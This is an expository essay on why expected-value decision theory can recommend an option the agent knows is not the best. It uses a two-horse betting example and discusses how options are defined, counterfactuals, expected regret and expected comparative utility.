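# Why decision theory can recommend a choice the agent knows is not the best one

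## The bet, and the terms needed to discuss it

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they do not know everything that affects the result. An agent is anyone who can deliberate and act, usually a person. The descriptive branch of the field covers what people in fact do, and the normative branch covers what it would be rational to do. Martin Peterson's *An Introduction to Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with casinos. It is a descriptive question why people gamble in Las Vegas when they know they will almost certainly lose money in the long run, and a normative question whether they ought to gamble as much as they do.

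According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the orthodox normative theory is essentially the rule that, under uncertainty, an agent should prefer the option with the greatest expected value. An option's expected value is the average of the values it might turn out to have, weighted by their probabilities. Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory* (2014) traces the idea to eighteenth-century debates about the worth of gambles and credits Daniel Bernoulli with the first precise statement of something like it.

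The rule sometimes recommends an option that the agent knows, before choosing, is not the best one available. This can look like an error. Even a small bet on a horse race can create such a situation.

### The two horses

Horse A and horse B race each other. Each has an even chance of winning, and a tie is impossible. The agent may bet on one of the horses or keep her money. A winning bet gains her 9, and a losing bet costs her 10.

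| | A wins (probability 0.5) | B wins (probability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on A | +9 | −10 |
| Bet on B | −10 | +9 |
| Keep the money | 0 | 0 |

The rows are her options. An option is something an agent can make true by deciding to. For example, she can make it true that she bets on A. "Bet on the winner" has no row because she does not know which ticket that is, though one can dispute whether leaving it out is fair.

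Each column is a state, a way the world might be that, together with an option, determines what happens. In *Decision Theory*, Johanna Thoma describes states as conditions outside the agent's control that matter for what she should do. The states must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, which is why the case rules out a tie. Each cell holds an outcome, the result of one option in one state.

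An option's prospect is the list of its possible outcomes, each with its probability. Betting on A gives an even chance of +9 and an even chance of −10, and so does betting on B. The two bets therefore have the same prospect, even though their outcomes differ whichever horse wins. The prospect of keeping the money is 0 for certain.

Suppose that A will in fact win. Then the actual value of betting on A, meaning the value of the outcome that would in fact result, is 9. The actual value of betting on B is −10, and that of keeping the money is 0. The agent does not know which column she is in, so she cannot compare the actual values of the two bets. She can compare expected values. Write $a_i$ for an option, $s_j$ for a state, $p(s_j)$ for the probability of that state and $v(o_{ij})$ for the value of the outcome that the option has in it. With $n$ states,

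$$EV(a_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} p(s_j)\, v(o_{ij})$$

Bradley and Thoma both give this formula, though like most decision theorists they write "utility" for the value of an outcome. For the race it yields:

- Bet on A: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−10) = −0.5
- Bet on B: 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 9 = −0.5
- Keep the money: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0

Keeping the money ranks above betting by half a unit. The −0.5 is an average. A single bet leaves the agent either 9 up or 10 down, but over many such bets she would lose about half a unit per race.

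### What is odd about the recommendation

Recommendations that may turn out badly are ordinary, and the standard teaching examples all include one. Thoma imagines deciding whether to live on a boat in the Caribbean for a year. Living on the boat has a value of 200 if it is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, while staying at home has a value of 100 in either case. Bradley describes someone late for an appointment who can walk (−1 whatever the traffic) or take a bus (1 in light traffic, −2 in heavy). Thoma and Bradley both set the chances at one half. Peterson describes a heart patient who can expect to live 1.5 more years without a transplant. With a transplant, the patient has a 7.1% chance of dying within about 18 days and a 71.2% chance of living 14.8 years, with two smaller groups in between. These figures assume, for simplicity, that genes alone determine how long the patient survives.

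| Choice | Recommended option | Its expected value | Expected value of the alternative | Chance that the recommended option turns out best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoma's boat | Live on the boat | 110 | 100 | 50% |
| Bradley's bus | Take the bus | −0.5 | −1 | 50% |
| Peterson's transplant | Have the operation | about 11 years | 1.5 years | 92.9% |
| The two horses | Keep the money | 0 | −0.5 for either bet | 0% |

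The horse race differs from the other cases in the last column. The sailor, the commuter and the patient can all hope that the option they choose will turn out to be the best. The agent at the races cannot, because whether A or B wins, a bet on the winner would have left her better off.

Put exactly, the puzzle is this. The agent knows that one of the two bets is better than keeping the money, but of neither bet does she know that it is the better one. She has an unidentified better option: she knows that it exists, and does not know which one it is. She lacks an identified better option, a particular bet that she knows to be better than the option the theory recommends. The difference lies in where the word "knows" stands. With $K$ for "the agent knows that", $k$ for keeping the money and $\succ$ for "has a higher actual value than", the first of these is true and the second false:

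$$K\,\exists x\,(x \succ k) \qquad\qquad \exists x\,K\,(x \succ k)$$

This is not a contradiction. A shopkeeper can know that one of her assistants took money from the till without knowing which one did.

It may still seem wrong that the agent's knowledge that exactly one of the bets will pay makes no difference to the calculation. Suppose the bets were instead on two separate races, with the same odds and stakes, and she could bet on one horse in the first race, on one horse in the second, or on nothing. There would then be a one-in-four chance that both horses lose, in which case keeping the money would be best. Yet each bet would have the same prospect as before, and so the same expected value, −0.5. An option's expected value depends only on its own prospect, which doesn't include which state brings which outcome. The fact that one bet is sure to win shows up only when the rows of the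 table are compared state by state, so averaging each row separately leaves it out.

### What the table takes for granted

The calculation assumes that money measures value, which is false for many people when the sums are large. In *Decision Theory FAQ*, the forum writer crazy88 (2013) offers a choice between a certain million dollars and an even chance of three million. The gamble has the higher expected sum, 1.5 million, but many people would take the sure million. An agent who starts with nothing might value no money at 0, one million at 1,000 and three million at 1,500. For her, the sure million has an expected value of 1,000 and the gamble 750. Such an agent has even more reason not to bet at the races, because each unit of the 10 she could lose matters more to her than each unit of the 9 she could win. The assumption does exclude some people who should bet, such as a traveller who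 needs exactly 9 more for the last train home.

The example also assumes that the agent cares only about the money. Thoma reports a test from the philosopher James Joyce: if the agent would prefer an outcome with some circumstance to the same outcome without it, the description of the outcome should mention the circumstance. If the agent enjoyed having a horse to cheer for, that pleasure would have to be included in four of the six cells, and if it were worth more than half a unit, decision theory would recommend betting.

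Finally, the agent's bet neither affects which horse wins nor is a sign of which one will. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 work made tables of this kind standard, required the states to be causally independent of what the agent does. Bradley explains that this allows the same probabilities to apply to every row. crazy88 shows what goes wrong otherwise with the example of a man who considers stealing a coat. Whether he is charged and jailed or stays free, he is better off with a coat than without one, so theft looks better in every state, even though it makes a charge likely.

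### What axiology ranks and what decision theory ranks

The word "better" has been used in two senses, one for outcomes and one for options. Axiology is the theory of which outcomes are better than which. Given the assumption about money, +9 is better than 0, and 0 is better than −10. This ranking does not depend on probability, so if A wins, betting on A has a better outcome than keeping the money, whatever anyone had reason to believe beforehand. Decision theory ranks options by how rational it is to choose them given what the agent believes and values. *Probability in Ethics* similarly distinguishes evaluative questions from normative questions about what we ought to do.

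When the agent says that one of the bets is better than keeping the money, she is comparing outcomes in the actual state. When she ranks keeping the money first, she is comparing options given what she knows. Both rankings can be correct, and they differ only because she doesn't know which state is actual. Bradley notes that an agent who knows the true state should pick the option she considers best, so if this agent learned that A will win, she should bet on A.

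But a decision theorist needs to know how far apart the outcomes are in value to the agent, as well as their order. If the winnings rise from 9 to 11 and nothing else changes, the outcomes stay in the same order and the same option is best in each state, but either bet now has an expected value of +0.5 and keeping the money drops to last place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to measure these distances, due to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Given three outcomes, the method is to find the gamble between the best and the worst that the agent likes exactly as much as the middle one. If she likes a holiday in Bangkok exactly as much as a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

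Keeping the money lies 10/19 of the way up the scale from −10 to +9. The agent should therefore bet only if her chance of winning is more than 10/19, or about 53%, and each horse gives her a 50% chance.

### Right decisions and rational ones

Textbook authors distinguish between right and rational decisions. Peterson calls a decision right if and only if no other possible outcome is better than its actual one. He calls it rational if and only if the agent does what she has most reason to do at the time of choosing. His example of a right but irrational decision is King Carl of Sweden's attack at Narva in November 1700, with 8,000 men against a Russian army about ten times as large. According to Peterson, most historians think the attack was irrational because it was almost certain to fail and promised little even if it succeeded. But a blizzard blinded the Russians, and the Swedes won in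 under two hours.

In Peterson's opening case, Columbus put the westward distance to the Indies at 2,300 miles when it was about 12,200, and he survived because America was in the way. He came home famous but not rich. If his geography had been correct, he would have been both. Taken literally, the definition of "right" counts that as a better possible outcome, so his decision to sail was not right, even though staying at home would have brought him less. It is more sensible to compare the actual outcome only with what the other options would have led to in the same state, which makes sailing right. Both readings give the same result for the two horses, since a winning bet yields the highest figure in the table.

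In the race, the right decision is to bet on the horse that wins, while the rational decision, if expected value is the correct measure, is to keep the money. Moral philosophers draw a similar distinction in the meaning of "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* distinguishes an objective, or fact-relative, sense from one that takes into account what the agent does not know.

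Whether the agent should bet depends on how she describes her aim. Peterson treats rationality as instrumental, meaning that a rational agent does what she has most reason to expect will fulfil her aim, whatever it is. If her aim is to get the best result on offer, and nothing less counts, she should bet, because each bet has an even chance of achieving that and keeping the money has none. If her aim is money, and more is better in proportion, she should not bet. crazy88 writes, in passing, that a decision maker "aims to choose the act that will have the best outcome". Taken literally, that is the first aim, and an agent who had it would never keep her money in this race. The advice to maximise expected value suits an agent with the second aim, who cares how far an outcome falls short of the best.

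Peterson puts rational decisions ahead of right ones because often nobody can foresee which act is right, whereas theories of rationality use only the information available at the time. This reasoning fits Narva well, where a more cautious king who declined to attack could have believed, on good grounds, that his decision was right as well as rational. The agent at the races cannot believe this about keeping the money, because she can foresee that it is not the right act, even though she cannot foresee which act is.

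## Listing the options: can you choose to bet on the winner?

One quick reply to the puzzle is that the agent doesn't have the better option. On this view, she can bet on A or on B but not on the winner, and a theory of choice isn't at fault for failing to recommend something she cannot choose. Whether she can bet on the winner matters because, if that option had its own row in the table, the row would show +9 in both columns, and decision theory would recommend it over every other option.

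Savage's system allows betting on the winner as an act, because an act is any function that assigns an outcome to each state, and "9 if A wins, 9 if B wins" is such a function. Mullen points out in a doctoral thesis, *Options for Decision Theory* (2018), that Savage's acts therefore include things nobody would ordinarily call options. An agent can prefer a sure 9 to a sure 0 without being in a position to take the sure 9. Philosophers have written little about what puts an agent in that position. Mullen knew of only five substantial discussions for decision theory, and *Options as mentalia* (2026), a conference abstract, still describes the work as scarce.

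### The safe

Mullen imagines standing in front of a locked safe without knowing the combination. In a weak sense he can open it, because he is awake and physically able to dial any combination, and nothing around him would get in the way. If the lock takes three digits, one of the thousand sequences he could dial will open the door. But he cannot open it by deciding to open it, because he would still have to choose which digits to dial, and he doesn't know the right ones. The agent at the races has the same problem with two horses. She can resolve to bet on the winner, but she still has to tell the clerk which horse she wants, and she doesn't know which one will win.

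The agent controls her own actions but doesn't know which bet will win. If she were told that A will win, she would bet on A, just as Mullen would open the safe if he were given the combination. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, describes a case where information would not help. Suppose that arriving at a pub 17 milliseconds after a certain second would set off a wonderful course of history, and arriving one millisecond later a terrible one. Even if God revealed this to you, you could not act on it, because nobody can time their steps so finely. Hájek concludes that the exact arrival times are not genuine options. A bet on A is a genuine option because the agent can place it whenever she likes, even though she cannot tell whether it will win.

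Betting on the winner is not an option for her merely because she would succeed if she tried. Suppose she has a hunch that A will win and would follow it, and A is in fact going to win. If success by trying were enough, "bet on the winner" would count as an option, though she would succeed only by luck. Mullen discusses an example against this criterion from earlier work by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz. Rob wants to cook Alice's least favourite meal and suspects, without being sure, that it is haggis rather than risotto. If he is right, he would succeed by trying. Cooking her least favourite meal is still not an option for him, because if it were, we would evaluate it without considering the chance that he is wrong about haggis.

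### Certainty before and after deciding

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, has a case that matches the race almost exactly. You may eat one of two berries. One is a blueberry and the other a poisonous tutsan berry, and you do not know which is which. Schwarz uses it to separate two conditions that a description might have to meet before it counts as an option:

- Modal Certainty: the agent is certain that she can make the description true.
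- Deliberational Certainty: the agent could rationally become certain that the description is true merely by making a decision.

Eating the blueberry plausibly meets the first condition, since you may be certain that one of your available decisions would lead to your eating it. It fails the second, because whichever berry you decide on, you will still be unsure whether it is the blueberry. The same is true of betting on the winner. The agent is certain that one of her two possible bets is on the winner, but no decision at the counter can make her certain that she has placed that bet.

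Schwarz shows what goes wrong in the arithmetic if such a description gets in. One version of decision theory weights each outcome $o$ by its probability given that the agent does the thing in question:

$$EV(X) = \sum_{o} v(o)\, p(o \mid X)$$

Given that she bets on the winner, the probability of losing 10 is zero, so the sum is 1 × 9 + 0 × (−10) = 9. This calculation leaves out the risk that made betting unattractive, though she is just as likely to pick the wrong horse as before. For the same reason, Schwarz says, it would be wrong to represent someone as choosing to buy a losing lottery ticket when she does not know it will lose.

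### What the rows should contain

Deliberational Certainty is so severe a test that, strictly speaking, ordinary acts fail it too. The agent may decide to bet on A and find that the window has closed. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, thinks that decision theory goes wrong when people apply it directly to ordinary actions, because it assumes what he calls action omnipotence, that agents can perform whatever they choose. For example, someone would rather see a film than stay at home with a book, but he can only get there by bus, and there is an even chance of a strike. The expected value of going to the film is an average over what happens if he goes, so the chance of a strike does not affect it.

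One repair is to evaluate attempts. In Pollock's example, you are offered ten dollars for wiggling your left index finger in ten minutes, or a hundred for wiggling the right one, which is paralysed and may not recover by then. If the chance that it will move is $p$, trying to wiggle it is worth $100p$ dollars, and you should choose it whenever $p$ is above 0.1. But sometimes you cannot even try. If you have watched a wooden block burn to nothing, nothing you could do would count as trying to paint it red. Pollock adds that you may be unable to try to paint a block because it is in a pile and you do not know which one it is. This is close to the agent's difficulty with the horses.

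His own measure allows for this:

$$U(A) = p(\text{can try } A)\,\bigl[EV(\text{try } A) - EV(\text{do nothing} \mid \text{can try } A)\bigr]$$

The subtraction removes whatever the agent would get anyway. Suppose she will receive ten dollars whatever she does. She can either take one extra dollar for sure or go for another ten, which she has an even chance of being able to try for and would certainly get if she tried. Without the subtraction, we compare half of 20 with 11, which wrongly favours the extra dollar. With the subtraction, we compare half of 10 with 1, which favours going for the ten. Pollock proves that ranking actions in this way is the same as ranking policies of the form "try to do it if you can try".

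The result for "bet on the winner" depends on what counts as trying. If trying requires a plan that picks out the horse, the agent cannot try, and Pollock stipulates a value of 0 for such cases. Under the policy "try to bet on the winner if you can", she then doesn't bet. If a guess counts as trying, she can certainly try, but the attempt is worth −0.5 like any other bet on this race, so neither reading gives her a row worth 9.

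Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that theories of practical rationality should evaluate decisions rather than ordinary non-mental actions. The blog post *What are our options? (again)* quotes a case of his that makes the idea attractive. A hiker, Jane, comes to a raging creek. She can in fact ford it, and fording it has the highest expected value of anything she can do. But the water is fast and up to mid-thigh, and she seriously doubts that she can get across. Hedden suggests that she ought not to ford the creek. If her option is deciding to ford it, failing halfway is one of the possible outcomes and counts against the decision.

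On this view the agent at the races can decide to bet on A, bet on B or keep her money. Perhaps she can also decide to bet on the winner. Schwarz reports that Hedden considers a view on which an agent can decide to do something as long as she does not believe that the decision would fail, and this agent thinks she has an even chance of succeeding. Adding this row to the decision table would be harmless, though, because the decision could only lead her to guess at the counter, and a guess is worth −0.5.

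In *Options Must Be External*, Koon (2020) rejects the view that options are decisions. Pollock also objects to it, because decisions have side effects of their own. For example, his decision to run for Congress might anger his wife, although she might get excited about the campaign once he was running. It seems wrong to judge running by the effects of deciding to run. This objection makes little difference to a bet on a race unless the agent finds deciding stressful.

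Mullen agrees with Hedden that options are decisions, and in the typical case he requires the agent to be certain that she can make them. His example is two levers that each deliver $100 when pulled, one of which may jam. If pulling either lever were an option, the two options would have equal expected value, since each pays the same when pulled. But you should clearly try to pull the lever that won't jam, and Mullen thinks this holds however small the chance of a jam.

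The agent at the races is certain that she can make each of her three decisions. She is also certain that she can make the decision that will win, since it is one of the two decisions to bet. Mullen sees the same difficulty in Rob's case. If Rob is certain that he can cook either dish, and that one of them is Alice's least favourite, he is certain that he can cook her least favourite meal. So certainty about what one can do is not enough to exclude the unwanted description, and Mullen's account also needs something like Schwarz's second condition.

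It also has an odd consequence for a compulsive gambler who is certain, wrongly, that she can decide to keep her money. Keeping it is her best option. Mullen holds that an agent ought to do as much as she can of her best option, and this gambler can do none of it, so there is nothing she ought to do. Mullen provisionally adds that nobody ought to take an option with a lower expected value than another, so she still ought not to bet.

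Schwarz thinks that the problem of description arises again for decisions. If A is going to win, deciding to bet on A is also making the winning decision, and we need a rule for which of these descriptions goes into the table. Sometimes no suitable description is available. Schwarz takes an example from Richard Jeffrey, whose version of decision theory he adopts. A marksman in effect chooses between thousands of slightly different positions of his joints, none of which he could describe in detail. If he is offered a prize for deciding on one exact configuration, specified in numbers, he is not irrational if he fails to win it, even though he could have adopted that position.

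Schwarz's solution is to represent each available decision by a label that doesn't describe it. He compares the agent to a robot that can send various commands to its motors. The robot may learn that after one command it usually moves left, but that on a slippery floor it often stays where it is. It only needs a label for the command to which it can attach these probabilities. The agent at the races similarly has three labels, say X, Y and Z. Given X, she is almost sure she will get a ticket for A, and she gives that ticket an even chance of winning. Given Y, the same is true of B, and given Z she keeps her money. None of the labels makes her sure of getting a winning ticket. Schwarz still accepts "bet on A" as an entry in decision tables, because this simplification rarely changes what the theory recommends.

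### The better bet is still in the table

The reply is therefore right that "bet on the winner" is not one of the agent's options, but it doesn't follow that she has no better option. Schwarz treats eating a berry and eating a blueberry as one act with two descriptions when the berry is a blueberry. Likewise, if A is going to win, betting on A and betting on the winner are the same act. Removing the description "bet on the winner" doesn't remove that act, which is still in the top row of the table. If B is going to win, betting on the winner is the same act as betting on B, which is in the row below.

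Schwarz's Cover condition requires that, for anything the agent can make true, some option on the list would make it true if she chose it. She can make it true that she bets on the winner, so one of the rows must do this, and one does. That is enough for the puzzle, because she knows that one of the options in her table is better than keeping the money, and the table needs only the three options she already had. Someone who walks away from a safe with a fortune inside is in a similar position, because he knows that one of the thousand sequences he could have dialled would have made him rich.

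A defender of the reply may say that a fact has no bearing on what the agent should do if she cannot use it to guide her choice. That may be true, but it is a claim about what matters in choosing, and it needs its own argument.

Now suppose a broker who knows which horse will win offers to place the bet for a fee of 2, but will not tell the agent which horse it is. Hiring the broker brings 9 − 2 = 7 whichever horse wins, so its expected value is 7 and decision theory recommends it. The agent still doesn't know which horse will win, but she can now choose to have a bet placed on the winner, because the single decision to hire the broker leads to a winning ticket in both columns.

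Real brokers make mistakes, so strictly the option is hiring the broker, and the mistakes belong among the states. If the broker picks the right horse with probability $q$, the option is worth

$$9q - 10(1-q) - 2 = 19q - 12,$$

which is above zero as long as $q$ is more than 12/19, or about 63%.

Even with a perfect broker, the agent gets 7 whichever horse wins, when betting on that horse herself would have brought her 9. She knows this when she pays the fee. So the theory can recommend an option she knows is not the best, even when she can bet on the winner through the broker.

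### Is there a winner to bet on?

All this assumes that one of the two bets would bring in 9 if she placed it. But if she keeps her money, she places neither, and Hájek argues that an act nobody performs has no consequences. At most there are consequences it would have had, and he doubts that there is a truth about those when chance is involved. He holds that if nobody tossed a fair coin, it is false that it would have landed heads and also false that it would have landed tails, because it might have landed either way. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker would call both claims indeterminate, but Hájek's argument requires only that they are not true.

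The doubt can arise even without chance. Hájek quotes an example from Hare's *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter* (2011), in which nobody spun a wheel of fortune with red and black sectors. The exact force of a spin would determine the colour, but "if you had spun the wheel" doesn't specify the force, so Hare says there is no fact about which colour would have come up.

How far this affects the two-horse case depends on whether and when the horses run. The owners might hold the race only if the agent bets. If she keeps her money, the race is never run and neither horse wins. If Hájek is right, it is then not true of either bet that it would have brought her 9. In that case neither bet was better than keeping the money, so she did not know that one of them was.

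Hájek's opponents, whom he calls counterfactists, believe that for every unrealised possibility there is a definite course that history would have taken. They can compare claims about these possibilities to predictions. "The coin will land heads" can be true before the toss, so perhaps "the coin would have landed heads" can be true even if nobody tosses it. Hájek answers that for most predictions, there comes a time when everyone can see whether they were correct, and an ordinary event makes them true. Neither holds for a claim about how an untossed coin would have landed.

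Even if the counterfactists are right, the agent cannot be sure that one of her bets is better. The owners would hold one race if she bet on A and a different race if she bet on B, and a different horse might win each. If the results are independent, both bets might lose, as with the bets on two separate races.

Her expected values stay the same throughout. Hájek thinks there can be probabilities even where there are no truths about what would have happened. The chance that A wins given that she bets on A can be one half, even though she never bets on A. He therefore wants consequentialist moral theories to use expected value. He gives the example of a psychopath who considers wiring a doomsday device to go off if a fair coin lands heads. If he did this, billions of people might die, with a chance of one half, but it is not true that they would. Considering only what would happen therefore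 fails to explain why the act is wrong.

Most races go ahead whether or not one spectator bets. If she keeps her money and A wins, we would naturally say that A would still have won if she had backed it, and that she would now be 9 better off. Hájek disputes even this, because any action disturbs the surrounding electromagnetic field and the disturbance spreads at the speed of light, so a race that starts after the bet is not wholly independent of it. This standard seems too strict for most horse races, though a very close finish might depend on something tiny. Hájek admits that his view goes against common sense when it rejects ordinary claims about what would have happened over the next few minutes or hours.

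The doubt is weakest if the race is already over and the result is in a sealed envelope. The agent's bet cannot change the result, so the same horse has won whichever bet the agent makes. A sceptic could reply that, if the laws of nature settle everything in advance, a different decision now might have required a slightly different past. But the sceptic would have to believe that this different past included a different winner. Otherwise, the agent knows that one of the two tickets on sale is already a winning ticket.

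## Ranking the options: how an option that is never best can come first

With only two options on the table, an option that is sure not to be the best could never have the highest expected value. Write $v(a,s)$ for the value of what option $a$ brings in state $s$. If the states do not depend on what the agent chooses, a state has the same probability in every row, so the gap between two expected values is the average of the gaps in the separate states:

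$$EV(a) - EV(b) = \sum_s p(s)\,[v(a,s) - v(b,s)]$$

Suppose $b$ is certain to turn out worse than $a$. Then every bracket is positive, the average of the brackets is positive too, and $b$ has the lower expected value. (The proof fails if the choice is a sign of which state is actual, as when a predictor is involved, because the probabilities can then differ between rows.)

A third option makes room for the puzzle, because the rival that does better can change from state to state. If A wins, keeping the money falls 9 short of betting on A, and if B wins, it falls 9 short of betting on B. But the proof compares two rows at a time, and keeping the money does better than either bet in one of the two states. Against the bet on A, the sum is

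$$EV(\text{keep}) - EV(\text{bet on A}) = 0.5 \times (0-9) + 0.5 \times (0+10) = 0.5$$

and the bet on B gives the same figure with the states swapped. In every state, some bet beats keeping the money. There is no bet that beats it in every state, and the proof needs one.

Whichever horse wins, one bet gains 9 and the other loses 10, so someone who bought both tickets would be sure to lose 1. An agent who cannot tell the tickets apart therefore has no reason to expect either one to do better than an average loss of 0.5.

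### Expected regret

In decision theory, regret is a measure of shortfall and need not involve any feeling. An option's regret in a state is the best value available in that state minus the value the option brings. An agent who wants to fall as little short of the best as possible might therefore try to minimise expected regret. As David Robert notes in *The Principles of Rational Choice* (2025), this always leads to the same choice as maximising expected value. To see why, write $m(s)$ for the best value available in state $s$:

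$$\sum_s p(s)\,[m(s) - v(a,s)] = \sum_s p(s)\,m(s) - EV(a)$$

The first sum on the right is the same for every option, so the option with the highest expected value has the lowest expected regret. In the race that sum is 9, which is what the agent could expect to gain if someone told her the winner beforehand.

| | Regret if A wins | Regret if B wins | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A | 0 | 19 | 9.5 |
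| Bet on B | 19 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Keep the money | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the agent keeps the money, she is certain to have a regret of 9. If she bets, she has an even chance of no regret, but if she loses, she ends up with 19 less than she could have had.

If A's chance of winning is $p$, a bet on A has an expected regret of $19(1-p)$. This is below 9, the expected regret of keeping the money, when $p$ is above 10/19, or about 52.6%, the same threshold found earlier from the scale of values. Likewise, betting on B comes first when $p$ is below 9/19, or about 47.4%. Keeping the money comes first only between these figures, where she knows very little about which horse will win. This band exists because a losing bet loses more than a winning bet gains. If a winning bet gained 10 instead of 9, the band would shrink to a single point, at even chances, where all three options would tie.

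### Other rules on the same table

Expected value is only one way to rank options. Maximin ranks them by their worst outcome, maximax by their best, and minimax regret by their largest possible regret. An agent could also choose the option most likely to turn out best.

| Rule | Keep the money | Either bet | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | 0 | −0.5 | Keep |
| Maximin | 0 | −10 | Keep |
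| Minimax regret | 9 | 19 | Keep |
| Maximax | 0 | 9 | Bet |
| Maximise the chance of doing best | 0 | 0.5 | Bet |

Maximin and minimax regret give the same recommendation as expected value here, but their recommendations don't depend on the horses' chances. If the agent became 99% sure that A would win, a bet on A would be worth 8.81 on average, yet both rules would still recommend keeping her money.

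Maximising the chance of doing best will appeal to anyone who thinks the agent should never choose an option she knows is not the best. In this race, that rule never recommends keeping the money. But it ignores the size of the loss, so it would still recommend betting if a losing ticket cost her 10,000.

Schwarz's textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives a simple reason to prefer expected value to such rules. A good rule should consider all the outcomes an act might have, and not just the best, the worst or the likeliest, and it should give likelier outcomes proportionally more weight. Robert has an example that shows the danger of planning for the likeliest state alone:

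| | State 1 (0.51) | State 2 (0.49) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 110 | −1,000 | −433.9 |
| Second option | 80 | 110 | 94.7 |
| Third option | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An agent who prepared only for state 1 would take the first option and run a 49% risk of disaster. The third option isn't the best in either state, but it is hard to believe that she should take anything else.

### Expected comparative utility

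A rule can take account of both probabilities and the size of losses and still recommend a bet on the horses. Robert (2024), in *Expected comparative utility theory*, proposes that we compare each option, in each state, with its best rival in that state, and then average the differences:

$$ECU(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,\Bigl[v(a,s) - \max_{b \neq a} v(b,s)\Bigr]$$

This is close to the negative of expected regret, but it compares each option with the best of the others. In a state where an option is best, its score is therefore its lead over the runner-up, whereas its regret would be zero.

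If A wins, a bet on A is 9 ahead of its best rival, keeping the money. If B wins, the bet on A is 19 behind the bet on B. Its score is therefore 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−19) = −5, and the bet on B scores the same. Keeping the money is 9 behind the winning bet in both states, so it scores −9. The theory therefore recommends betting, on either horse.

The full theory has one more step. Robert thinks an option worth choosing should score at least zero, but in this race every score is negative. He therefore subtracts from each score the highest score among the alternatives. Both bets then score 0 and keeping the money scores −4. This step never changes the order of the options.

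Under Robert's theory, an option that is never best is at a disadvantage because it never gets credit for a lead, but it can still come first. Suppose there are two equally likely states. Option A brings 9 in both, B brings 10 in the first and 0 in the second, and C brings 0 in the first and 10 in the second. A is always 1 behind the best option, so it scores −1. B and C are each 1 ahead of the next best option in one state and 10 behind the best in the other, so they each score −4.5. The theory therefore recommends A, as expected value does.

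Suppose each of two even-chance bets gains $w$ or loses $l$ compared with the sure option, and exactly one of them wins. Under Robert's theory, a bet scores $\tfrac{1}{2}w - \tfrac{1}{2}(l+w) = -\tfrac{1}{2}l$ and the sure option scores $-w$, so the theory recommends betting when $l$ is less than $2w$. Expected value recommends betting only when $l$ is less than $w$. In the race, $l$ is 10 and $w$ is 9, so the theories disagree. If a losing ticket cost 17, each bet would lose 4 on average, and Robert's theory would still recommend one.

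### The case for the theory

Robert begins with choices in which the agent knows the state. Suppose an option is worth 100 in two situations, and its alternatives are worth −100 in the first and 99 in the second. The agent should take the option both times, but Robert holds that it is more worthy of choice in the first situation, because it is better than the alternatives by 200 instead of 1. Regret doesn't reflect this difference, since the best option has zero regret in both situations.

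To extend the idea to uncertain choices, Robert uses a principle from the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood, who named it after the wizard Gandalf. It says that a choice should depend only on how the options compare with one another in each state, not on whether the state itself is pleasant or nasty. Robert therefore scores the options in each state as if the agent knew that state to be actual, then averages each option's scores across the states.

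But expected value also satisfies Wedgwood's principle, as long as the states are independent of the choice. If we add 100 to every cell in one column, all the expected values rise by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. The disagreement must therefore come from the claim about choices under certainty. One can accept that missing the 100 would be a worse mistake in the first situation without accepting that leads should count when the agent is uncertain. Credit for a lead makes no difference to which option comes first under certainty, because it goes to the option that was already on top, but it can make a difference under uncertainty. In the race, a winning bet beats keeping the money by 9, and that 9 counts twice, once in favour of the bet and once against keeping the money. Keeping the money beats a losing bet by 10, but that 10 counts only once.

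### The effect of other options

Now suppose the clerk stops selling tickets on B. Robert's theory always agrees with expected value when there are only two options. The bet on A scores −0.5 and keeping the money scores 0.5, so the agent should keep her money. If the clerk starts selling tickets on B again, the agent may bet on A, even though A, the stakes and the odds are the same.

Robert reports a version of this objection from Paul Bartha. An assassin can use poison or a dagger, and the target may be in any of three equally likely places. The poison is worth 12, 6 and 6 in these places, and the dagger is worth 3, 12 and 12. Both theories recommend the dagger. The assassin then finds a second, slightly bigger dagger, which is as good as the first except in one place, where it is awkward and worth 11 instead of 12. Robert's theory now recommends the poison.

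Robert admits that this is counterintuitive. He replies that the assassin should still prefer the dagger, but that the option it is rational to prefer may not be the one worth choosing. This reply depends entirely on his argument about certainty, and it means the assassin chooses the poison while rationally preferring the dagger in his hand. Robert also suggests ignoring outcomes with tiny probabilities, so that nobody can manipulate the ranking by inventing far-fetched alternatives. That would not help with the horses, since B has an even chance of winning.

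A related problem arises when an agent can do the same thing in slightly different ways. Robert's solution, adapted from Johan Gustafsson, is to define an option as a set of acts that the agent could intentionally perform together at a given time, with no further act she could add. If she can press a green or a red button with either index finger, she has four options, one for each combination of button and finger.

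Applying this to the race reverses the result. The agent can presumably hand over her money with either hand, so she has two ways of betting on A and two of betting on B. If A wins, the best rival to betting on A with the left hand is betting on A with the right, which also gains 9. The lead of 9 disappears, and each bet scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−19) = −9.5. Keeping the money still scores −9, slightly more than a bet, so the theory now recommends it. In general, if every option has a twin that is equally good in every case, no option is ever ahead of its best rival, and expected comparative utility equals expected regret with a minus sign. So the theory recommends a bet on this race only if we ignore the different ways of placing one, which Robert's own rule for listing options doesn't allow.

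### Why should averages decide?

No single bet on the race brings −0.5, so the agent may wonder why that figure should matter to her. The traditional answer is that averages predict what happens over many repetitions. Schwarz calculates that the chance of getting 40% tails or fewer is 0.377 in ten tosses of a fair coin, 0.028 in a hundred, and less than one in a million in a thousand. More generally, the law of large numbers states that as independent trials of the same kind accumulate, the proportion of each outcome is increasingly likely to be close to its probability.

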